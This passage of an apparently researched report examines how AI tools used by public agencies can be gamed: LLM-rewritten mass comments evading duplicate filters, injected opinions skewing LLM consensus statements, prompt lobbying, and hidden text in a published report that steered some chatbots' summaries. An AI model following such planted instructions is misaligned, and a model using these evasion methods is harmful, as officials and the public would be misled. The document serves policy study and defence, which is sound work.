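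Dorr proposed tags that distinguish what a person heard from what AI composed. Liu suggested more detail for riskier uses, from a simple label up to a record of what a person reviewed and edited. The editing record would help most in telling the three problems apart. It could show that a finding first appeared in the AI's draft and that the doctor left it unchanged, which suggests an honest error. If Brewer's clinic had agreed to the attorney's request, the record would also have shown that someone deleted the mention of the grandchildren from the note.

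## Mass comments and the summarising of public opinion

A proposed rule can attract thousands or even millions of comments, more than any official could read. An interested party can therefore distort the agency's view of public opinion by sending comments in bulk, making one campaign look like many independent people, or signing comments with the names of people who never wrote. These methods can work even if no comment contains a false fact or hidden instruction, whereas a party gaming a bid or a benefit claim has to change what one file contains.

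### How software turns comments into a summary

Analysts usually begin by removing duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, software can split each comment into short phrases, count the phrases that two comments share, and divide by the number of distinct phrases across the two. Two letters of 100 phrases each that share 80 have a similarity of 80/120, or 0.67. A tool that merges anything above 0.5 would treat them as one letter with a count of two. If an LLM rewrites one of them so that they share only 5 phrases, the similarity falls to 5/195, or about 0.03, and the tool counts them as two independent comments. Tools that compare meaning instead of wording can catch the rewritten letter, but they may also merge comments from strangers who happen to agree.

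The next step groups comments by theme. A model gives each comment a label, such as "cost to small shops", and officials may see a list of themes ordered by the number of comments. Rewritten letters that got through the first step move their theme up this list. If the tool also sorts comments by type of author, letters falsely signed as coming from tenants or nurses would make a trade group's concern look widely shared.

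A large docket, the file of comments on a rule, may be too long for a model to process at once, so the agency can have the model summarise it in batches and then summarise the summaries. A point that appears in every batch will probably survive both rounds, but a point made by only one person can be lost in either, however good it is. A model may then draft the agency's replies theme by theme. US agencies have to answer significant comments, so if the summaries leave one out, the agency could fail to write a required reply.

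### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The proceeding drew more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

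Fake comments came from both sides. A campaign for repeal, funded by the broadband industry, produced about 8.5 million that used real people's names and details without their consent, according to Law&Crime. The campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. A company that pays for public support in bulk can therefore receive fabricated support without asking for it. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million other fakes to one college student in California who wanted to keep the rules.

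The commission had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so the case is better evidence of how easily people can fake public opinion than of what fake comments achieve. It also predates LLMs that write well. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier pointed out in 2021 that investigators had caught this operation because it was relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to produce comments that seem genuine at the same scale.

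### The Southern California air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters by charging fees on new gas units and setting sales targets for electric ones. The district usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* described the vote at the time as a decision to consider more alternatives to the fees.

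GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

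According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, district staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three had no knowledge of one. Even if those five were a random sample of the people named, the share of emails sent without the named person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People who discover their name on a stranger's letter may also be more likely to reply than people who sent one. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

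Staff also noticed that several emails presented as coming from different people had the same CiviClick address. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. The shared address is ambiguous, since an advocacy platform might also relay messages for people who had agreed to send them.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. He made the denial after the Los Angeles Times report, and some later accounts, including a June 2026 legislative analysis, still call the emails AI-generated. The denial could be true even if many of the names were false, because anyone can put a stranger's name on an ordinary template. Whether the named people agreed matters more to the district than what software wrote the text.

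It is also unclear how much the emails affected the outcome. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. In a sponsored article, Klink credited the platform with making the ultimate difference, but he had a reason to advertise his own success. By his count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the board meeting to speak for or against them, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge.

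Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also said they had never sent the comments on air rules that carried their names. Those comments came through a different company, Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In March 2026, 22 California officials asked the state's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate the two California campaigns, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the Southern California rules. Takemura reported the same month that no formal investigation had begun.

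California's legislature acted sooner, passing a bill on the subject in August with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send roughly as many as a person ordinarily would. Because the ban covers only AI, it would not apply to a campaign that put false names on conventional form letters. If Clevinger's denial is accurate, the ban would not cover a repeat of his company's campaign, even if the names were used falsely.

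### When models disagree about the same comments

An agency's picture of public opinion depends on its choice of model even when every comment is genuine. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about the foods that shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. Each model labelled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and identified the comment's main argument.

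The models were good at labelling support or opposition, matching the researchers' own labels on 93% to 96% of a sample of 150 comments. They did less well at identifying arguments. In the first test of this, the models chose their own themes, and the researchers merged labels with similar meanings before comparing them. In the second, the models had to choose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same docket.

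| How the four models labelled a comment | Own themes | Experts' 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The figures in the middle column overstate the problem. A convenience store worker wrote that minimum stock levels would cause perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this argument as a burden on small stores, two as an impact on small business and one as wasted inventory. An official would learn much the same from the first three labels, though the fourth is more specific. The experts' categories are a fairer test because their wording is fixed, and the models still agreed on fewer than a third of comments when using them. Mistral's themes matched the researchers' on 41% of the sample, and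 Gemini's on 70%. Some mismatches may be reasonable readings, since a comment can make several arguments and the sample reflects only one reading of each.

An agency that checked only support and opposition would find the four models nearly interchangeable, although they would give officials different accounts of why people objected. These differences also make gaming harder to detect, because a theme could rise to the top of the list due to a campaign, a real public concern or the choice of model. Running a second model on the same comments would help rule out the choice of model as the cause.

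Najera and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to decide which comments a person should read. In a trial with 40 comments, a human reader changed 21 of their labels after seeing the models' labels, and nine of the new labels expressed an idea that no model had offered in the first round. The study did not measure whether the changes were improvements, and it covered only one, fairly technical docket. A more polarised docket could give different results.

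### Injected opinions in consensus statements

Researchers have also used LLMs to write a statement that a whole group could accept. The model must estimate the balance of opinion, and one participant may try to skew that estimate. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this with opinions from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed policies such as the minimum wage.

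The tests covered 62 questions and seven fairly small LLMs. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one person's opinion with an injected text for or against the policy, and kept only cases where the model's original statement had matched the majority view. The misalignment rate is the share of these statements that then changed between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity.

Ambiguous statements, which often came from evenly split groups, were the easiest to shift. An injection in favour of the policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones into agreement. Injections against the policy were less effective, turning 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones into disagreement. Direct orders to the model, and instructions to present agreement as impossible, worked better than emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics.

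These figures probably overstate what the injected instructions achieved. Replacing one opponent with a supporter turns a 2–2 split into a 3–1 majority in favour, so a faithful statement should lean towards agreement. The same swap turns a 3–2 majority against into a 3–2 majority in favour. A reversal is clearly the model's mistake only when the original majority was larger, and the published averages combine narrow and wide majorities.

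Gudiño-Rosero then added defences in stages to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. Without defences, its misalignment rate was 57.9%. A detector that deleted suspected injections reduced the rate to 47.7%, and converting each remaining opinion into a stance with a list of reasons reduced it further to 41.6%. Training the model to tally the stances before writing produced the largest drop, to 20.2%.

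The detector caught over 99% of the injections and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements were still wrong. Injected text that reached the model therefore can't explain most of the remaining errors. More likely, the model was bad at working out the majority opinion, which would also explain why training it to count helped so much. A model without this training had a misalignment rate of 29.6% when given a calculator for the tally, so an agency could get much of the benefit without retraining.

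The full defence changed the direction of about 15% of statements even when nobody had attacked. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study a published detector and write text that evades it. These tests used fixed attacks, so they did not cover that case.

One injected text among five opinions has far more weight than one among 20,000 comments. But if an agency summarises its docket in small batches, a single injected comment could still distort the summary of its batch, and a campaign might place such comments in many batches. The experiment used neither real rulemaking comments nor the largest models, so its results can't be used to estimate how often this would work.

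### Does volume matter if agencies don't count votes?

Officials who make rules are supposed to weigh evidence and legal arguments, so one comment with good cost data should outweigh a million slogans. Technical agencies probably follow this principle more closely than boards with elected members do. Mass comments can still harm the rule itself, because officials can weigh only the arguments that reach them, and the volume of comments affects which ones do.

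Suppose a docket has 1,000 independent comments, and five of them raise a safety problem that nobody else mentions. If staff read a random sample of 200, they have a 67% chance of seeing at least one of the five. A campaign then adds 20,000 letters, each worded differently enough not to be removed as a duplicate. The chance falls to under 5%, even if staff don't treat comments as votes. To restore it, staff would have to read 4,200 comments, which at two minutes each would take 140 hours instead of less than seven.

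AI can process every comment, so agencies no longer need to sample them, but officials can still miss the safety point. It now accounts for 0.02% of the docket instead of 0.5%. In a list of themes ordered by size, it will sit far below the campaign's theme, and an official who reads only the top of the list won't see it. Agencies could avoid this by also listing arguments that few people made, especially those that cite evidence.

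When AI makes objections easy to write, a variety of arguments may strain an agency more than many identical comments. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, describes a British service called Objector that scans planning applications, rates the possible grounds for objection and writes the letters. Its users are real people, and their objections may be valid, but a planning authority that takes arguments seriously has to check each one. A hundred letters that each cite a different policy could take longer to deal with than 20,000 copies of the same complaint.

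Elected officials also treat volume as a sign of how strongly people feel. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the California law, makes this point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Commenting used to take effort, which showed that a person cared, but AI can reduce that effort to nothing. "How do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" he asks. Officials who stop trusting comments may turn to lobbyists and trade associations instead, which would add to the influence business already has over rules.

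### What filtering does to sincere form letters

Identical letters can be genuine. Unions, patient groups and tenants' associations give their members templates because many people lack the time or confidence to write a comment from scratch. If software reduces 5,000 such letters to one example, officials should at least see the number beside it. They also need to see anything individuals added. A shopkeeper may add the actual cost of new refrigerators to the end of a template letter, and a tool that keeps only one copy of the letter would discard that useful detail.

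Removing duplicates can also favour the less honest campaign. A volunteer group that openly shares one template is reduced to a single entry with a count, while a campaign that pays for thousands of rewritten versions looks like thousands of independent people. Once groups learn this, even honest ones have a reason to disguise their templates.

Checking for AI-written text is a poor substitute for confirming that the named person agreed to the comment. A positive result doesn't show whether they did, and a false name on a human-written template would go undetected. The California law lets agencies use a tool to check whether AI was involved, but it also protects people who use AI to take part, including those who rely on it because of a disability. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed an earlier version of the bill because they thought it would make it harder to participate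 without doing much about fraud.

Checking consent addresses the fraud more directly. The South Coast district is considering human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine. Asking at the time of filing should work better than writing to people months later, which drew replies from five of 172. But each extra step will discourage some sincere commenters. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed for the article, worries that people will hold back if they fear a data leak, and prefers a light check such as asking for a ZIP code. That would do little to stop a firm working from a marketing list, which probably includes ZIP codes. A confirmation link sent to the commenter's own email address would be harder to fake, though people without email would need another way to confirm.

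## Influence over the criteria, the system and its sources

An interested party can also influence an AI system before it processes any files, by helping to decide what criteria it applies, who builds it or which outside sources it uses. Researchers studied how industries shape the work of public bodies long before AI arrived, and their findings are the best available guide to what might happen now.

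### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mainly benefits them. An industry may want subsidies, state-enforced prices, limits on new competitors or help against substitute products. Stigler expected powerful industries to prefer limits on new competitors over subsidies, because new firms would enter the market and claim a share of any subsidy. Voters might reject such favours in an informed vote, but they cannot vote on every regulation, so they leave the choice to representatives.

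Stigler tested the theory on American truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways with mostly short hauls had more reason to want low limits. Across 48 states, each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Limits were also higher where farms had more trucks and where roads were better, although the link with roads was weak for six-wheel trucks. These results show whose interests the limits matched, but not how the railways influenced them. There is more direct evidence from Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000.

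Stigler claimed that regulation works this way "as a rule", and a retrospective on ProMarket lists that claim first among his article's weaknesses. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book from the Tobin Project, argues that people have often exaggerated capture and that many agencies have strong defences, including the courts, the press and public comment periods. But the courts may offer less protection than the book suggests. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner studied 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution and found that courts reviewed only 8% of them.

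### Information capture

A party can also gain control of a rule without winning over any officials. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture, which means gaining influence by controlling or overloading the information an agency depends on. Unlike a mass comment campaign, which repeats a simple message, information capture relies on detail that few people can check.

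Suppose an agency proposes an emissions limit for industrial furnaces. The manufacturers file test data, engineering reports and cost models, then follow up with calls and meetings. US law requires the agency to consider the comments it receives, so its staff spend their time on the manufacturers' material and have less for their own analysis. A local health group cannot afford an engineer to check the cost models, and eventually it stops taking part. That leaves nobody outside the industry to point out which parts of the material are wrong or irrelevant, so the manufacturers don't have to convince their opponents.

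Wagner argues that this can happen even to officials determined to resist pressure, and even when firms do not intend to overwhelm anyone. She blames what she calls filter failure. In most settings, people who want an audience have to select and condense what they say, but administrative law gives participants almost no reason to do so. An agency can exploit the same weakness by burying its own choices in a long technical document. Wagner draws mainly on pollution rules, so her argument applies less well to an ordinary benefit claim, where the claimant is rarely the party with more resources.

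### How much influence business has

The best-known statistical test is *A Bias Towards Business?* by Yackee and Yackee (2006), which covers more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence grew with the business share of the comments.

Firms may have this influence because they know most about the costs and the machinery, in which case an agency that listens to them may write a better rule. They may also have better lawyers, or have met the officials before the comment period began. An agency that wants to reduce undue influence needs to know which explanation is right, because limiting business comments would do harm if firms were simply better informed.

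Other research suggests that business influence depends on the circumstances. Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. Maraam Dwidar, whose work is featured in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A small public interest group may therefore be able to make up for a lack of money by finding unusual allies.

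Groups can also lobby the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews important regulations. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to their text, especially when different groups agreed. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

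Business groups also seem to have a much larger presence in these reviews. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* summarises a campaign group's own study, which found that 65% of participants in review meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. It also found that rules discussed at these meetings were 29% more likely to change. However, controversial rules probably attract more meetings and need more revision anyway, so the meetings may not have caused the changes. Overall, the research suggests that business has an advantage, but a less general one than Stigler claimed.

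### Shaping the criteria and prompts

These studies all concern human officials. If an agency uses AI, a party could try to influence the prompt, meaning the instructions the agency gives the model. Researchers have observed parties influencing the content of rules, and those rules often set the criteria that a model applies. Lobbying could plausibly extend to prompts, since a single sentence in a prompt can affect every file in a programme, but this is an inference.

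Suppose a solicitation gives price 60% of the marks and experience 40%. Firm A scores 90 for price and 60 for experience, a total of 78. Firm B scores 70 and 95, a total of 80, and wins. Now suppose the model's prompt limits experience to contracts with national ministries. If this lowers Firm B's experience score to 80 and leaves Firm A's alone, Firm B's total falls to 74 and Firm A wins, although neither the bids nor the published weights have changed. Firm A could have won this way by persuading the agency to change how experience is scored, without tailoring its own bid. Its argument might be sound if work for ministries really is different, but the danger is that the other bidders never get to answer it.

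Officials can also bias a model without meaning to. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher (2026) warns that LLMs tend to follow a user's hints as well as explicit requests. Over a long conversation, they may start to treat a user's assumption as fact. An official who accepted an industry's cost estimate at a meeting could therefore pass it on to the model by mentioning it in a question. Ascher recommends that anyone reviewing an output also see the prompts behind it. In the example above, the prompts would reveal the narrow definition of experience, but the reviewer would still have to recognise that it favoured one firm.

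### Choosing and building the system

Whoever chooses or builds an AI system can influence every decision it supports. Albania's case shows why the builder's integrity matters, although the system there is not known to have been manipulated.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister and promised that public tenders would become completely incorruptible. The decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). In practice, Diella answered simple questions from portal users, and DW found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions.

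Rama has said that Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. This was still a plan in August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). However, Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understands that the government will buy a different AI system for this work.

Prosecutors are investigating suspected corruption at the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella. They have examined 19 of its procurements, worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They accuse senior officials of helping a criminal group choose winners in advance and inflate tender values. They also allege that the group used threats and violence against competitors. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors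 suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

No court has established these accusations. IntelliNews reported in August that none of the accused had been indicted. An appeals court has overturned part of the asset seizures. In early November, AKSHI's former director was still under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Albania's High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the police, and she was also under a travel ban.

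The suspect tenders did not include the development of Diella, and even convictions of everyone involved would not be evidence that anyone had manipulated its outputs. Such evidence would have to come from the system itself, such as a biased instruction or a pattern of answers that favoured certain firms without good reason. Outsiders would struggle to find it, because by October 2025 the government had published no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. AKSHI had also not answered Brojka's questions about AI in procurement by the time of the May 2026 paper.

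A future procurement system could also favour corrupt firms without anyone tampering with it. Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders may learn to prefer the firms that won them, including those that won through hidden corruption. Brojka recommends removing tenders flagged for corruption from the training data. That would help, but undiscovered rigged tenders, which are probably the best disguised, would remain.

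A system also cannot detect pressure that leaves no trace in its files. Brojka describes amendments to Albania's procurement law that allow AI to support tasks such as automatically suspending and resuming tenders in response to complaints. If someone threatened a bidder into withdrawing a complaint, the withdrawal would look genuine on file, and the system might resume the tender.

### Influencing outside sources

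Some AI systems search the web or a collection of studies for background. A party can influence these systems without submitting anything to the agency.

Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes a published report containing hidden text that seemed designed to influence AI summaries. The report, from the company RWA.io, covered tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. Transparent text on the cover and page 9 instructed AI summarisers to promote the company. Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at a Korean financial institute, noticed it after converting the file to plain text. RWA.io's chief executive told Turrin that the company had not known about the text, accepted responsibility and was trying to trace its source.

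Turrin gave the report to four chatbots and asked them to name the recommended solution or leading source in the field. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io. Claude did too, but warned that the file contained hidden instructions, while Gemini named something else. Turrin concludes that the hidden text fooled two of the four. However, Turrin did not repeat the test with a clean copy of the report. A chatbot might well name the company that published the report even without hidden text, especially as Turrin worded the question to match the instructions. The case shows that such text exists in published reports, but not that it works. No public body was involved, although a financial regulator could easily use AI to summarise such a report, and a filter that checks only submissions would miss the hidden text.

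A company could skew an AI system's answers without any hidden text by ghostwriting a study for an outside academic to sign. A search tool might then present the study as independent evidence. This is an inference, but it fits Ascher's observation that past writing on a policy problem may shape what an LLM produces about it.

Much of the harm would come from counting the same evidence several times. Suppose ten studies ask whether a chemical is safe, each with a 70% chance of being right, and the answer was a toss-up beforehand. Seven find it safe and three find it unsafe. If all ten are independent, the odds that it is safe are

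(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁷⁻³ ≈ 30 to 1.

Now suppose the manufacturer produced all seven favourable studies from one set of data. They should count as one study at most, which leaves one favourable study against three unfavourable ones. The odds are then (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³⁻¹, or about 5 to 1, that the chemical is unsafe. A summary saying that most studies found it safe would be accurate but badly misleading. To avoid this, the agency would need to know who funded and wrote each study and where the data came from, which is information that ghostwriting conceals.

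### Whether reading everything weakens capture

AI could weaken information capture because a model can process thousands of pages that staff don't have time to read. Firms would find it harder to hide a weak cost estimate in a long appendix. AI could also make it cheaper for poorer groups to stay involved. The second effect may matter more, since in Wagner's account the industry's material goes unchecked once those groups drop out. The health group in the furnace example might use an AI tool to find the one assumption that doubles the manufacturers' estimated costs.

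The opposing argument is that a model works from the text it receives, so whoever supplies the most text will have the most influence. More text does not always help, since making more points sometimes helped and sometimes hurt in Suttle and Lillis's legal trials. But each side in those trials had one short argument, whereas a real rulemaking record might contain 40 technical reports from manufacturers and a single letter from a health group. Even a model that ignored repetition would have to take nearly all its figures from the manufacturers, because it cannot use tests that nobody ran or data that firms withheld.

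AI also makes long technical submissions easier to write, so firms may file more of them. Agencies can also add to the volume of text. According to Ascher, the Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to use Google Gemini to write proposed rules. Officials still have to check a model's output, and Ascher points out that checking a summary of comments may mean reviewing the comments all over again. Staff time could therefore still limit how much an agency can review, even if a model processes every comment.

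AI is likely to help most when good evidence against the industry's position is already in the record but hard to find, and least when the industry supplied almost all the evidence. Many technical rules are probably closer to the second case, because regulated firms often have the best access to the relevant data. Wagner's proposed reforms include appointing advocates for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented. Ascher thinks LLMs can be useful for arguing against a proposal, so an LLM could do part of this job cheaply, but someone would still have to pay for independent tests.

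An agency could measure how much volume affects a model's conclusions by having it summarise a record twice, once in full and once after staff had removed repetition from the longest submissions. If the conclusions changed, the model was probably responding to volume. Ascher suggests running a model on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summary with the agency's own analysis. This could reveal missed arguments, but it assumes the earlier analysis is reliable. If an industry had captured the original rulemaking, a model could pass the test by reproducing the same bias.

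## What human reviewers catch and miss

In nearly all the systems described so far, an official makes the final decision. This protects against a manipulated model only if the official sees enough of the file to notice the problem. An official who reads only a summary that contains the false income from the housing example can apply the rules correctly, give sound reasons and still grant the allowance to someone who does not qualify.

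To catch an error in an AI summary of a form, an official has to open the form, notice that the figures differ and trust the form over the summary. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead her to skip any of these steps. A heavy caseload can have the same effect, even on an official who distrusts AI.

### Experiments with algorithmic advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, in the sense of people following the algorithm more than the expert.

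The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

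Only the third experiment used civil servants (1,345 of them), and it found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might return as memories of the scandal fade.

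These results offer only limited reassurance about corrupted summaries. People who follow an algorithm no more than they follow an expert may still trust both too much. The participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas an official reading a summary may have to look for it. If selective adherence does affect officials, their checks could also be uneven, and they might be more likely to miss an employer's false allegation when it fits a stereotype about the worker.

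### What officials do with LLM drafts and summaries

In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues recorded how eight adjudicators used the model's draft questions. The adjudicators left 22% of the drafts unchanged, discarded 1% and edited the rest. Quality reviewers, who did not know who had written each version, preferred the edited versions to the model's own drafts. The adjudicators were not approving everything, but they had no backlog to clear, managers had helped choose them, and the researchers did not plant errors for them to find. It is also easier to judge a list of questions with the claim on the same screen than to judge a summary read in place of a long file.

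The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) comes closer to that situation. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had an LLM summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Officials with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Quality checkers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, and none of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

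Specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so this did not test whether officials catch errors. People may also fail to notice a summary's influence on them. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study by Sim, Eiger and Kohno in which participants watched a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian. When they read a summary that got a detail wrong, their memory of the animation shifted towards the summary. An official who reads a transcript and then a faulty summary could be affected in the same way, although a short animation is very different from a case file.

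The Home Office gave its AI tool for summarising asylum interviews to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Over the next four months, specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, equal to 15% of the original sample. The true share with serious gaps could be higher, because a summary cannot fail solely for scoring poorly on whether it omits the most important facts (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*).

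Caseworkers sent only seven reports of bad summaries to the inbox set up for them. Illingworth estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in those four months. If 15% of the summaries were faulty, there would have been more than 10,000 bad ones. Caseworkers may have noticed far more errors than they reported, since many may have corrected mistakes from the transcript without reporting them. The Home Office therefore can't learn from the inbox how many errors caseworkers missed.

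Ministers say caseworkers do not rely on the summaries alone. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Illingworth objects that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because a good summary can help someone read the full transcript faster, and some officials in the pilot said the summaries had helped orient them. The timings alone do not show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages.

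Better design may make people more critical of AI. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which pieces of LLM-written analysis to show people alongside an AI recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, these participants gave the same wrong answer less often than people working alone did. The comparison matters because an official who reaches a wrong answer after seeing AI advice might have reached it anyway. Summaries are harder to study than recommendations because a reader may rightly accept nine facts in a summary and wrongly accept the tenth.

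None of these studies gave officials deliberately corrupted summaries and counted how many they caught. Agencies are adopting AI summaries anyway. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who is barred from working with children, attaches these summaries to about 1,200 referrals a month and has published no accuracy figure.

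### How many corrupted outputs remain

The effect of the missing figure, the catch rate, is easy to calculate. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 files, 1% contain an attempt at manipulation, as in the résumé study, and 15.8% of attempts succeed, as in the municipal experiment without defences. If officials catch a share c of the corrupted outputs, the number left is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.158 × (1 − c).

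| Catch rate | Corrupted outputs caught | Corrupted outputs left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 16 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 75% | 12 | 4 |
| 90% | 14 | 2 |

Every input here is an assumption, because neither study measured real attempts against a public body. If 5% of files contained attempts, every number in the last two columns would be five times as large.

An average catch rate can also hide the most important failures. If attempts are spread evenly over the six aims in the municipal experiment, the 16 corrupted outputs include about six misrouted files, four with false payment details and three that disclose internal rules. Only about two contain a false summary or a requirement falsely marked as met. Officials could catch well over half the total and still miss the two outputs most likely to get an ineligible applicant approved.

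### Why rare attempts are hard to catch

Under these assumptions, about one file in 630 has a corrupted output. An official who handles 1,000 files a year would see one or two of these, and if she caught half of them, she would find fewer than one a year on average. Nearly every search for manipulation would turn up nothing, so she would have little reason to keep searching carefully.

People searching images can be much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a case file is a different task, so these percentages may not carry over.

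Officials also develop shortcuts that usually work. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Social Security Administration's appeals office reviewed disability decisions. The office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent, and that adjudicators had probably skipped steps in ways that generally still led to a correct result. Trusting a summary would be a similar shortcut, since it saves time on every file and rarely leads to a bad outcome.

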